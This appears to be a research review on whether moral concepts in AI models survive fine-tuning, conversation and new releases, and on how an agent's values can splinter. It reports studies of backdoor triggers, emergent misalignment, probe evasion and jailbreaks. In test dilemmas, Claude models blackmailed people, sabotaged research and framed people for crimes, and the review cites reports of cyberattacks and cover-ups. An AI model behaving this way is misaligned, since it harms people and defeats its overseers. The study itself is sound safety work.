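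The same models, including some closed ones, also tended to give lower prices to objects that appeared next to a wrongdoing. For Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation between moral and economic ratings was 0.73, compared with 0.05 between people's moral ratings and shop prices. Cho and colleagues didn't ask people to estimate the prices, so people might make a milder version of the same mistake.

Several other studies look at divisions within morality. Moral Foundations Theory, from psychology, distinguishes concerns about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for these concerns in 14 models from four families. They used short invented scenarios to find a direction in a model's activity for each concern, then checked whether it separated Reddit posts that people had labelled with that concern from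 other posts. They report that the models distinguish the concerns in a way that fits the human labels, and that pushing a model's activity along a direction shifts its moral judgements predictably. This is some evidence of a common pattern across networks, although comparing each model with the same human labels is a weaker test than comparing the models directly.

The theory also groups care with fairness, and loyalty with authority and sanctity. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) did not find this grouping in models from the OLMo family. The models' directions for the five concerns were distinct but shared a component, and care was consistently paired with sanctity. By contrast, *Steering Geometry* (2026) reports a good match with another psychological theory, Shalom Schwartz's circle of values, which places compatible values close together and conflicting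 ones opposite each other. Directions for compatible values were similar, and those for conflicting values were unrelated or opposed. Either result could reflect how people write about values as much as how they hold them.

Models' agreement with people can also depend on the choice of examples. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) found that four models gave moral ratings much like people's on 30 existing scenarios, but the match weakened when small wording changes altered the meaning. People rated campaigning to release rightly convicted prisoners as much less moral than campaigning to release wrongly convicted ones, while the models mostly rated the two alike. Newer models may do better.

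A more direct test would be to find a direction for cruelty in one network, translate it into another without using any moral labels, and check whether it still picked out cruel acts. The most informative cases would be those where the usual signs of cruelty are misleading, such as joking insults between friends or a polite letter meant to humiliate.

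## Do a network's concepts keep their meaning through further training and new versions?

Developers rarely leave a network alone once it works. They train a base model to predict text, then fine-tune it (train it further on a narrower set of examples) to follow instructions, and may fine-tune it again for mathematics or for work with software tools. Suppose someone wants an agent to avoid cruelty and ties this goal to a variable inside the agent's own network. For each situation, the agent computes

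cruelty reading = v · h,

where h is the network's representation of the situation and v is the direction that a probe has found for cruelty. Further training changes h, while v stays where it was.

### Three ways the goal can fail

Further training might move the network's concept of cruelty to a different direction, so that v now measures something else. It might change which cases the network represents as cruel. It might also leave the direction and the cases unchanged but alter how much the concept influences what the network does.

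Ordinary accuracy tests can miss the first two changes. Suppose a probe reads a number from the network and classifies a remark as cruel if the number is above 0.5. At first, the number equals the harm the speaker intends, on a scale from 0 to 1. After further training, it equals 0.3 times the intended harm plus 0.7 times the rudeness of the words.

| Remark | Intended harm | Rudeness | Reading before | Reading after |
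|---|---|---|---|---|
| A vicious insult | 1 | 1 | 1 (cruel) | 1 (cruel) |
| A friendly greeting | 0 | 0 | 0 (not cruel) | 0 (not cruel) |
| A polite letter meant to humiliate | 1 | 0 | 1 (cruel) | 0.3 (not cruel) |
| A joking insult between friends | 0 | 1 | 0 (not cruel) | 0.7 (cruel) |

If the developers test the probe only on vicious insults and friendly greetings, it scores 100% before and after. But an agent that relies on it will now send the humiliating letter and stop friends from teasing each other.

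We can't tell from the old probe which kind of change has happened. If the network still records intended harm somewhere else, a new probe trained on fresh labels that include polite letters and joking insults would find it. If no new probe can, the network may have stopped distinguishing those cases. The designer can correct a change of location by finding the new direction, but has to teach the network a lost distinction again.

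### Do old probes still work after fine-tuning?

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The 450 training prompts included contrasts such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?", so that the probes couldn't rely on alarming words alone. He then applied each probe, unchanged, to the developer's chat version of the base model and to a "distilled" version, which DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 examples curated with its stronger reasoning model, R1.

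To see whether the concept had moved, Tsatsos compared the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one in each model, and found that it had rotated by 17° to 35°. But the probes separated safe from unsafe prompts about as well as before. Their AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random unsafe prompt above a random safe one, was 0.88 to 0.93 on the base models and changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on the successors.

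Geometry explains why a rotation of this size does so little damage to a probe. Suppose the safe and unsafe prompts form two round, bell-shaped clouds whose centres are d standard deviations apart. A probe pointing straight from one centre to the other has an AUC of Φ(d/√2), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. If the probe is off by an angle θ, the separation along it falls to d × cos θ. At 30°, 87% of the separation remains, which would lower an AUC of 0.93 to about 0.90.

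On the distilled models, the probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation that a newly trained probe achieved, slightly more than the 82% to 86% that the angles predicted. A probe detects only movement along its own direction, so some of the rotation may have been into directions that don't affect its output. Distillation rotated the harmfulness direction about as much as it rotated 38 other directions that Tsatsos built from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt begins with "How".

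The probes' classifications were less stable than their rankings. A second set of prompts included requests that sound harmful but are benign. At its default threshold, the probe flagged 29% to 42% of these in the base models and 38% to 68% in the distilled ones, although the AUC on this set changed by less than 0.05 under distillation. This can happen because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If a benign prompt scores −0.4 and a toxic one 0.6, adding 0.5 to both keeps their order but moves the benign prompt above a threshold of zero.

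Whether such a shift matters depends on how the goal uses the reading. Adding a constant to every reading changes nothing if the agent only prefers plans with lower readings, but if it has a rule against any plan with a reading above zero, it will start refusing harmless plans.

These probes also never identified exactly the right cases. On the original prompts, their AUC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than that of a classifier given only the text, but on the second set the margin was as small as 0.03 for one model. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm. A probe like this can survive fine-tuning and still be a poor basis for defining a goal.

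Directions can also move during the original training. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) tracked sparse autoencoder features across checkpoints and found that their directions kept drifting after their meanings had formed, and settled only late in training. How much representations change also depends on the type of training. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos found that models trained only by reinforcement learning had barely changed from their base models. Their representations of each prompt had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 to the originals, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 after distillation. The reinforcement learning models therefore couldn't be used to test whether a probe still works after representations change.

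Using the probe's own score as a training signal is riskier. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) warns that if the probe stays fixed during this training, its score may fall while the unwanted behaviour continues.

### Moving a direction into another model

Researchers can also steer a network by adding a direction to its activity to change its output. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) tests whether steering directions trained to improve mathematical reasoning in one model also work in related models. It swaps them among the base, chat and mathematics versions of Qwen2.5, and between the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1. Most swaps gave a worthwhile gain over using no added directions, which suggests that fine-tuning had largely preserved these directions.

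Copying a direction from one model to another only makes sense if the numbers in their activations correspond. Tsatsos cites research by MacDiarmid and colleagues on models with a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour. Directions for detecting the trigger transferred between models with the same base model, but not between models with different ones.

For models that don't share a base, researchers can learn a map. Oozeer and colleagues reported in 2025 that interventions on internal activity can be transferred between large language models, and *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) proposes using small models to steer large ones. *PRISM* (2026) sets out one way to do this for a smaller model and its larger sibling. It gives both models the same harmless inputs and fits

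larger model's representation ≈ W × (smaller model's representation) + b.

A steering direction is a difference between two representations, so the constant b cancels. If v is the direction in the smaller model, Wv is the corresponding direction in the larger one. *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (2026) averages a direction over several source models, then reconstructs it in a model outside that group using only that model's activity on a set of shared inputs. This means nobody has to label examples of the behaviour for the new model.

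This is a practical form of rebinding, since it restates a goal over v as a goal over Wv. Its weak point is the choice of shared inputs. *PRISM* keeps only the main directions along which the harmless inputs vary. If few of those inputs relate to cruelty, the map may discard most of the cruelty direction and still predict the larger model's activity very well on average. De Blanc's method also ignored what the agent valued and had the same flaw.

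### What fine-tuning adds

A probe or a steering direction tracks one concept at a time. To compare all the concepts in two versions of a model, researchers use a crosscoder, which is a sparse autoencoder that learns from both versions at once. It gives each feature one strength f for a piece of text and two directions, one for each model:

base activity ≈ constant + f₁b₁ + f₂b₂ + ...

chat activity ≈ constant + f₁c₁ + f₂c₂ + ...

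If b and c are about equally long, the feature matters in both models. If b has shrunk to zero, the feature appears to be new in the chat model. If c has shrunk to zero, fine-tuning appears to have removed the feature.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that many apparently new features aren't new. They compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, at a middle layer. The original crosscoder design found 3,176 chat-only features, but it penalises each feature by its activation times the combined length of its base and chat decoder vectors, which causes two errors.

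When a concept has a weak presence in the base model, representing it there may reduce the reconstruction error by less than it adds to the penalty, so training shrinks b to zero even though the concept is there. The crosscoder may also split a shared concept in two. Suppose a concept has strength 1 and a direction of length 1 in both models. A single shared feature adds a penalty of 1 × (1 + 1) = 2. A base-only feature and a chat-only feature that are always active together also add 1 + 1 = 2, so training does not favor the shared feature.

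To catch these errors, Minder and colleagues find the multiple of a chat-only feature that best fits the base model's activity and divide it by the best multiple for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it. Most of the original crosscoder's chat-only features failed this test. Another design, BatchTopK, drops the penalty and instead limits how many features can be active. Splitting a concept then uses two of the allowed active features instead of one, and most of the chat-only features this design found were genuine.

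Many of these features have clear meanings. Some respond to requests the model should refuse, and one responds when the user states something false. Another responds strongly to "When were you scared?" and much more weakly to "When are people scared?" About 40% are active mainly on the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's.

Minder and colleagues also tested whether the features affect behaviour. They added features to the base model's activity, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and compared the predictions with the real chat model's. Near the start of a response, the more chat-specific half of the top 3,176 BatchTopK features closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed 6%. Adding every feature closed 78% of the gap near the start but only 59% over whole responses, so the crosscoder misses a good deal of what fine-tuning changed.

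Minder and colleagues concentrated on the chat-only features, so their study provides less evidence about lost concepts. They also can't distinguish a concept the chat model has newly learned from an old one that has begun to respond to different text. This matters for a goal tied to an old concept, because a new concept need not affect the goal, but a change in what the old one responds to changes which cases the goal covers.

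Other work suggests that changes of the second kind are common. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) applied sparse autoencoders trained on base models to their chat versions. According to Tsatsos's summary, the reconstructions were 7% to 8% worse, and the base model's features remained relevant but activated in different patterns. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) reports that the overall representations stay closely aligned even after a lot of fine-tuning, while individual features change.

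Fine-tuning can also rearrange concepts that it wasn't aimed at. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) reports that after a model was trained on new facts, its representations of people and things the training hadn't mentioned had moved relative to one another. A single correction applied to all of them would therefore not put them back. Such movement can change which cases a network treats as similar.

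### When the concept stays and its influence changes

A chat model may refuse to answer a question that its base model would have answered. Shrivastava and Holtzman (*Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, 2025) trained probes on base models to predict their answers to such questions. They applied the probes to the chat versions and compared the predictions with the answers those models gave when jailbroken. The predictions matched well for many of the attributes they tested. Instruction tuning had changed what the models would say but left much of the underlying information in place.

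Training can also give a concept more influence. A model fine-tuned on a narrow set of harmful examples may start to behave badly on unrelated subjects, which is called emergent misalignment. *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* investigates the cause in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on each model before fine-tuning it on data such as bad medical advice, then checked which of the existing features became more active. These included features for villainous characters and for gaslighting. The models already had a concept of a villain, and after fine-tuning it began to affect their answers on other topics.

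*Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, by Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, explains the spread by the overlap between feature directions. A network represents many more features than it has dimensions, so their directions can't all be perpendicular. If the direction for "careless advice" has a cosine similarity of 0.3 to the direction for "malice", pushing the network's activity one unit along the first raises the reading for malice by 0.3. So a developer who strengthens one valued concept may also strengthen others whose directions are close to it.

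It may be possible to watch for this during training. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tracks seven trait directions, including one for power-seeking, and finds that the drift follows one dominant axis. But when fine-tuning updated all of a model's weights, the drift reached its full size within ten steps. After that, its size did not indicate how far the misalignment had progressed.

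### Changes without any training

The cruelty reading can also change during a conversation, even though the network's weights don't change. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell true from false answers to yes-or-no questions, mainly in the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. They then checked how the probes scored answers at different points in a conversation.

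In their simplest test, Lampinen and colleagues told the model that it was "opposite day". After a few exchanges, false answers scored as more factual than true ones. A direction for ethics flipped in the same way. The probes may have detected only which answer the model was expected to give, so for the main experiments the researchers also trained the probe on opposite-day examples. The probe then had to rely on something that stayed the same whether or not the model was supposed to answer truthfully.

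The flips still happened. In one conversation, the model came to assert that it was conscious, and in another it discussed the spiritual power of chakras and ended up describing itself as a god. The probe still scored basic science questions correctly, but on questions about the conversation's subject it now scored the false answers as more factual than the true ones. The model's own accuracy on the questions followed much the same pattern.

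| Questions | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| The model's consciousness | 86% | 36% | not tested |
| Chakras | 78% | not tested | 0% |

Lampinen and colleagues attribute the flips to role-play and doubt that the model's underlying knowledge changed. In an argument between two characters about whether they were conscious, the readings flipped back and forth as the speaker changed. Replaying a conversation the model hadn't written had a similar effect. Science fiction stories that were clearly presented as stories changed the readings much less.

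Or perhaps the direction always meant "true according to whoever is speaking", and the researchers had tested it only where that matched the truth. The concept would then have been stable but mislabeled. Under either interpretation, an agent whose goal used the direction would pursue the wrong things, and anyone who could talk to the agent could change what it treated as true. Steering was also unreliable, since the same intervention could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation.

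The evidence comes from a few conversations and concepts. The opposite-day result also appeared in Qwen3 14B, a model from another family, but that model wasn't accurate enough for the main experiments. Within the Gemma family, the changes were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter model and slight in the 4-billion one. If that pattern continues, the problem will be worse in more capable models.

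### Do values taught through reasons reach new situations?

The experiments above start from a concept that a network already has. Developers also try to teach networks values, which need to apply in situations that the training never mentioned. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of doing this at the AI company Anthropic. Its main test put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

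| Training data | Misbehaviour in the dilemmas |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also reasons about its values | about 3% |
| More of the same (85 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma (3 million tokens) | about 1% |

The AI behaves well in every example of both 30-million-token sets (a token is a word or part of a word), so the drop from 15% to about 3% comes from the way it explains itself. In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the AI only talks about it. This data worked as well as a dataset 28 times its size that closely resembled the test. It also gave the best results on a broader automated audit, where training on dilemmas similar to the test had helped much less.

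The quality of the reasoning seems to matter most. Claude wrote the advice and then revised it in light of its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should act and why. Without that revision, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

In another experiment, training a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well cut its rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although none of these texts concerned blackmail. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning. But the reinforcement learning used environments meant to make the model less harmful, and Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that the improvement would persist in environments that reward cheating.

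It is less clear what changed inside the model, because Kutasov and colleagues measured behaviour. They attribute the original problem to Claude's safety training, which consisted mostly of conversations and didn't cover work with tools. This explanation is consistent with the model already having the relevant moral concepts but not applying them when it acted on its own. In their tests, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. After training on the constitution, models also gave different answers about what "Claude" thinks and what "you" think. The values seem to be attached partly to a character, and like the readings in Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, they may weaken when the model plays another one.

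Anthropic has used these methods in all its production models since Claude Opus 4.5, with mixed results in practice. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also lists recent misconduct by Claude and other systems, including cyberattacks on real people and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. These reports are consistent with the large improvements the experiments showed on particular tests, but they suggest that good results on those tests are weak evidence of how an agent will behave in the situations it meets once deployed.

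### From one release to the next

Kutasov and colleagues also compare releases. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 directly on dilemmas like those in the test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than the later Opus 4.5 and Claude 4.6 models. Someone who looked only at the blackmail rate would have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved in Sonnet 4.5.

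That comparison concerns behaviour. The internal comparisons mostly involve a base model and versions fine-tuned from it. This is the easier case because the versions start with the same directions. A new release may come from a new base model, and its developers would then need a map like *PRISM*'s or a new set of labels. None of these studies follows a moral concept such as cruelty through several releases of one model family and records where the network encodes it, which acts it covers and how much it affects the model's behaviour. Outside researchers could attempt this with Llama, Qwen or Gemma, whose weights are public, but they would need Anthropic's help to do it with Claude.

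## What should happen when a valued concept splits or turns out to refer to nothing?

An agent that learns more about the world may find that a concept it values, such as cruelty, covers two different things or refers to nothing. It can then no longer follow that concept as a single thing from one version of its world-model to the next. A better map between the models won't solve this, because even a perfect account of the facts may leave open what the agent should now value.

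### One word for two things

For thousands of years, Chinese carvers worked jade that was mostly the mineral nephrite. In the 18th century, a similar stone began to arrive from Burma in quantity, and in 1863 the French mineralogist Alexis Damour showed that it was a different mineral, which he named jadeite. People now call both minerals jade. By contrast, although miners have often mistaken pyrite for gold, people call it fool's gold and don't regard it as a second kind of gold.

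Chemistry alone doesn't explain this, since jadeite and nephrite are different substances, just as pyrite and gold are. The philosopher Joseph LaPorte argues that earlier use of the word for jade didn't settle whether it applied to the new stone, so speakers had to decide. A jeweller who values jade for its toughness and polish has reason to value both minerals, while a collector who wants the stone that ancient carvers used has reason to value only nephrite, even if the two agree about all the chemistry.

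In 1973, the philosopher Hartry Field described a similar split in Newton's concept of mass. For Newton, a body's mass was its momentum divided by its velocity, and it stayed the same however fast the body moved. According to relativity, no single quantity has both properties. Relativistic mass is momentum divided by velocity, but it grows with speed. Rest mass doesn't depend on speed, but multiplying it by velocity gives the wrong momentum. Field concluded that Newton's word partially referred to each. On this view, a claim about mass is true if it is true of both quantities, false if it is false of both, and otherwise neither.

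Suppose an agent that knows only Newton's physics has to give a spacecraft as much mass as possible, and then learns about relativity, which distinguishes rest mass from relativistic mass. Adding steel increases both. Accelerating a 1,000 kg craft to 60% of the speed of light raises its relativistic mass to 1,250 kg but leaves its rest mass unchanged. The agent's old goal clearly favours adding steel, but it doesn't determine whether the agent should burn fuel to make the craft go faster.

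### Carbon-14 and chimpanzees

The diamond maximizer faces this problem when it learns about neutrons. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as carbon-12, but it has two more neutrons and slowly decays into nitrogen, with a half-life of about 5,700 years. The agent might count it as carbon because of its bonds, or exclude it because of its weight. Coherence allows the agent to assign almost any value to a rare isotope, as the earlier calculation with carbon-13 showed.

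The old utility function settles part of the question. It counts the time that carbon atoms spend in diamond, and a carbon-14 atom lasts about 8,300 years on average. Even if the agent counts carbon-14 fully, it will prefer to build with carbon-12, which is stable. The agent only has to decide how much to value those 8,300 years.

The same question comes up for the category "person" when we consider chimpanzees. If everything we meet is either a typical human adult or something like a rock, we don't need to know which features of persons matter. Chimpanzees can plan and seem to have some empathy, but they have smaller frontal cortexes than we do and lack language with human grammar. We could know all of this in detail and still disagree about how much to care about them.

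A programmer who redefines "person" as a list of abilities will settle the disagreement over who counts as a person, perhaps without noticing. A list that requires grammar excludes chimpanzees, but also human babies. A list that requires only planning and empathy may include several other species. Both lists would pick out the same individuals in a village of healthy adults.

### A person who divides

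In these cases, the parts differ, so a closer look might reveal which part mattered. In the philosopher Derek Parfit's best-known example from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the parts have no relevant difference. Surgeons transplant each half of a person's brain into a different body. Both people who wake up, Left and Right, remember her life, share her character and believe that they are her.

The original person can't be identical to both Left and Right, the people who result from the two transplants, because they are different people. Nothing favours one over the other, so it would be arbitrary to say she is only Left or only Right. But if just one transplant had worked, most of us would say that she had survived, and Parfit found it hard to see how the success of the other could mean that she hadn't.

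Suppose she values her own survival at 10 before the operation. Several rules extend that value to cases of division, and all of them give the same values when no one divides.

| What she values | Both transplants work | Only one works | Neither works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being identical to someone who is alive afterwards | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Having at least one successor | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Successors, each worth half | 10 | 5 | 0 |
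| Successors, each worth the whole | 20 | 10 | 0 |

The rule in the top row implies that she should pay the surgeons to ruin one of the transplants, and the rule in the bottom row implies that she should pay to divide again. The half-value rule resembles de Blanc's translation, which gave a new cell in the corridor half the value of an old one. Oddly, the half-value rule makes an ordinary transplant into one new body only half as good as survival.

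Parfit's own answer was that psychological continuity matters, rather than identity. This continuity consists of the overlapping chains of memory, intention and character that link a person to her later self. The patient has it with both Left and Right, so he thought division was about as good as ordinary survival. His view rules out the top row and seems to fit the "at least one successor" row best. But it is a claim about what she has reason to care about, which she couldn't have learned from the surgeons.

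### Features that stop occurring together

AI researcher Stuart Armstrong named this kind of breakdown "model splintering" in 2020. His illustration borrows two invented categories from fellow researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. "Rubes" are smooth red cubes that contain palladium and don't glow in the dark. "Bleggs" are furry blue eggs that contain vanadium and do glow. A machine that has sorted only typical rubes and bleggs could identify a rube by any of its five features. But a furry red egg that contains vanadium and doesn't glow matches a rube in colour and lack of glow, and a blegg in shape, texture and contents.

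Armstrong's definition builds on the condition for carrying values from one model to another. Let R be the old utility function, let w be a situation as the new model describes it, and let q(w) be the old model's description of the same situation. A candidate R* for the new utility function has to satisfy

R*(w) ≈ R(q(w)) for every w like those in which the agent learned R.

A candidate must also be simple to define. The old utility function splinters if no candidate qualifies, or if several qualify but differ substantially in the wider range of situations the agent now faces. Counting red objects and counting smooth objects both qualify as ways to count rubes, and so does any weighted average of the two counts.

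More detail doesn't always cause splintering. If the machine learns to distinguish red from reddish purple, and every reddish-purple object is also a smooth cube with the other features of a rube, the candidates still agree. Feature splitting in a sparse autoencoder may be equally harmless if the narrower features together cover what the broad one did.

The simplicity requirement excludes candidates such as "count every red object except this one", which would otherwise make every utility function splinter all the time. But the definition doesn't specify how simple a candidate must be or how far two candidates can differ before it matters, and Armstrong himself calls these terms weaselly. Whether a candidate counts as simple can also depend on the choice of variables. A rule that is simple in terms of temperature may be complicated in terms of the difference from a standard temperature.

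An agent can miss a split because of the order in which it learns things. Suppose an agent is trained on red cubes and blue eggs but at first records only their colour. It concludes that its task is to count red objects, and it still believes this after it learns about shapes. If it had returned to its training examples, it would have seen that "count cubes" fits them just as well. Armstrong therefore recommends starting from the original training situations when looking for splits, instead of from the agent's latest interpretation. De Blanc's robot similarly avoids drift by translating from its original utility function every time.

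Features that never varied in training are a further danger. An AI trained to tell happy humans from sad ones has seen no robots, so it might replace people with smiling machines. Armstrong suggests penalising situations that depart from whatever stayed constant in training. As he points out, this is far too strict by itself, because the date also departs from its training values, so someone still has to specify which constants may change.

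The main practical advantage of checking for splintering is that an agent could ask for guidance, or act more cautiously, when its candidate utility functions start to diverge. AIXI, by contrast, treats the move from classical to quantum physics like any other update, so nothing in its calculation marks the change as unusual.

### Testing concept extrapolation

Armstrong and his colleagues call the proposed remedy concept extrapolation: safely extending a concept from the situations where an agent learned it to new ones. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of it on a video game in which a character runs through a level full of obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" earned the same rewards. In the test levels, the coin could be anywhere.

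Their method, ACE, let an agent explore 50 of the new levels without rewards. ACE compared what the agent saw there with its training data and produced two candidate reward functions, which corresponded to the coin and the right-hand end. One version of the agent maximised the average of the two. For another, a person looked at two pictures, each showing success according to one candidate, and chose the right one. The agent then trained on that reward function.

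| Agent | Test levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right, jumping at random | 55.5% |
| Standard training | 59.1% |
| ACE, maximising the average of both candidates | 65.4% |
| ACE, after a person chose between the candidates | 71.7% |

The standard agent got the coin mostly because it was on the way. In one level, it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it, while the ACE agent went back for the coin in the same situation. So ACE changed what the agent pursued. But the paper's claim to have solved the problem is too strong, because the best agent still missed the coin in 28% of the levels. Some of those failures may have happened because the agent was bad at avoiding monsters, and the results don't separate these from failures to aim for the coin.

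More varied training can prevent the problem in the same game. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find coins placed anywhere at test time. This is simpler than ACE, but the designers have to know in advance which features will stop occurring together, whereas concept extrapolation is meant for splits they didn't foresee.

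ACE belongs to a family of methods that learn several rules from the same data and then choose between them, which works only if the intended rule is among those learned. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) examines such methods on unfamiliar, or "out-of-distribution", data and measures how often an unintended rule agrees with the intended one in training. In CoinRun the two always agree, so the training rewards contain no evidence about which rule is right. In standard image tests, the paper found that using the second-best learning algorithm could lower accuracy by up to 20 percentage points, and that generating more candidate rules didn't fix this.

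Work on ACE has continued as general machine learning research. ACE was proprietary in 2023, but Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues have since published a paper on it, *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (2025).

CoinRun is also an easy case because the designers knew they wanted the coin. Someone who looked at pictures of Left and Right might not already know what they want. Armstrong distinguishes preferences that people have but haven't expressed in enough detail from preferences that are themselves undefined. Asking more questions can resolve the first kind, but the second kind requires the person to make up their mind.

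### Choosing before the question is settled

An agent may have to act before it knows which reading of a valued concept is right. Suppose the concept has split into A and B, and the agent must choose among three plans. It assigns probability 0.5 to the reading that only A matters, 0.2 to the reading that only B matters, and 0.3 to the reading that both do.

| Plan | Value if only A matters | Value if only B matters | Value if both matter | Expected value | Worst case |
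|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 10 units of A | 10 | 0 | 10 | 8.0 | 0 |
| 2: 12 units of B | 0 | 12 | 12 | 6.0 | 0 |
| 3: 6 units of each | 6 | 6 | 12 | 7.8 | 6 |

Plan 3 has an expected value of 0.5 × 6 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.3 × 12 = 7.8. An agent that maximises expected value chooses plan 1 by a small margin. An agent that judges each plan by its worst case chooses plan 3, because it is the only plan that achieves something on every reading.

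Moving five percentage points from "only A" to "only B" is enough to put plan 3 ahead of plan 1, because plan 1 falls to 7.5 while plan 3 stays at 7.8.

A bigger difficulty is that the calculation assumes a common scale. One unit of B on the reading that only B matters has to be worth exactly as much as one unit of A on the reading that only A matters. Suppose instead that it is worth k times as much, and leave the other numbers alone. The expected values become

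plan 1: 8, plan 2: 3.6 + 2.4k, plan 3: 6.6 + 1.2k.

Plan 1 is best if k is below about 1.17, plan 3 if k is between 1.17 and 2.5, and plan 2 if k is above 2.5. The old concept didn't distinguish A from B, so it had only one scale and we can't use it to determine k. We could set k to 1 because a unit of either used to count the same. That is a reasonable default for jade, where one kilogram looked much like another. It is less convincing for persons if one reading of "person" requires language and the other requires only the capacity to feel pain.

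In this example, an agent using the worst-case rule chooses plan 3 for any positive k, because each of the other plans has a worst case of zero. But under this rule, an absurd reading can affect the choice as much as a sensible one. If the agent adds a reading on which every unit of A or B does harm, and doing nothing is an option, it will do nothing, however improbable that reading is.

It may be better for the agent to ask which reading is correct before choosing. If it could find out, it would get 10 from plan 1 in the first case and 12 in each of the other two, for an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.2 × 12 + 0.3 × 12 = 11. The answer is therefore worth up to 3 units, more than the difference between any two of the plans. This assumes that there is an answer. If Field's account of "mass" also applies to the valued concept, neither reading was ever correct, and the 0.5 and 0.2 aren't probabilities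 of anything. The agent could still use them as weights in a compromise, but someone would have to choose the weights.

### When there are no ghosts

A concept that refers to nothing seems easier to deal with. If an agent values the happiness of ghosts and there are no ghosts, then none are unhappy and the agent can pursue its other goals. In a follow-up to *The Pointers Problem*, Demski gives a harder version of the example, in which you and nearly everyone you know try to please the ghosts of your ancestors. This is how you explain why people should be honest, work hard and not murder their relatives, so you lose that explanation when you learn that there are no ghosts.

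Even this needn't be a problem for an AI that is trying to help you, if you already have settled views about how to live in a world without ghosts. The AI would only have to learn them. It is harder if you would be lost, and don't now trust that whatever you eventually came to believe would be good. Demski describes three ways you might react. You could keep your values and stop explaining them by ghosts. You could drop every value you had explained that way and live for pleasure, beauty and dancing. Or you could work out which values you would have held anyway and which ones the belief in ghosts had distorted.

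If the ghosts were your reason for three practices, you could also find a substitute for them, such as the oldest living members of the family.

| Practice | Keep the values | Drop the values | Serve the elders instead | Recover the purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling the truth | Continue | Stop | Continue if the elders want it | Continue, because people rely on each other |
| Leaving food at graves | Continue | Stop | Give the food to the elders | Perhaps continue, to remember the dead |
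| Shunning a family your ancestors hated | Continue | Stop | Ask the elders | Stop, unless there is another reason |

Most people would probably find the last column the most sensible, but it also requires the most judgement. Someone has to decide what each practice was for, and the people who followed it may have had several purposes or none that they could state. A reader of Demski's post pointed out that a person who lights incense for ghosts may also do it to fit in, or because they like incense.

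Another reader doubted that the crisis would be so severe, because most of our motives don't depend on the concepts we use to justify them. Someone who stopped believing in ghosts, for example, would still want to protect their family. This seems right about most people, but a machine whose designers defined its goal in terms of a single variable may have no other motives to fall back on.

### A lost faith

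The computer scientist Wei Dai doubts that even losing faith in God is a serious ontological crisis. The believer's model of the world contains God, the self, other people and inanimate matter. A former believer can keep this model and set the number of gods to zero.

One commenter objected that this depends on how the person's values are organised. If every duty follows from the single principle that we ought to do what God wants, removing God removes every duty. The commenter suggested that such a person could still do what God would want if God existed, just as people can take a fictional character as a role model. Dai replied that hardly anyone's values rest on that one principle, and that God's approval is usually one consideration among many, so the others remain without it.

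Suppose a believer's utility is 50 for pleasing God plus up to 10 for the welfare of her neighbours. As her belief in God fades, the expected value of pleasing God shrinks towards zero, and her neighbours' welfare gradually comes to determine everything she does. But if pleasing God takes absolute priority, even a one-in-a-billion chance that God exists outweighs her neighbours' welfare. She will go on acting like a believer unless she becomes certain that there is no God. AIXI-atomic behaves similarly, since it optimizes for the few universes in which its valued objects might exist.

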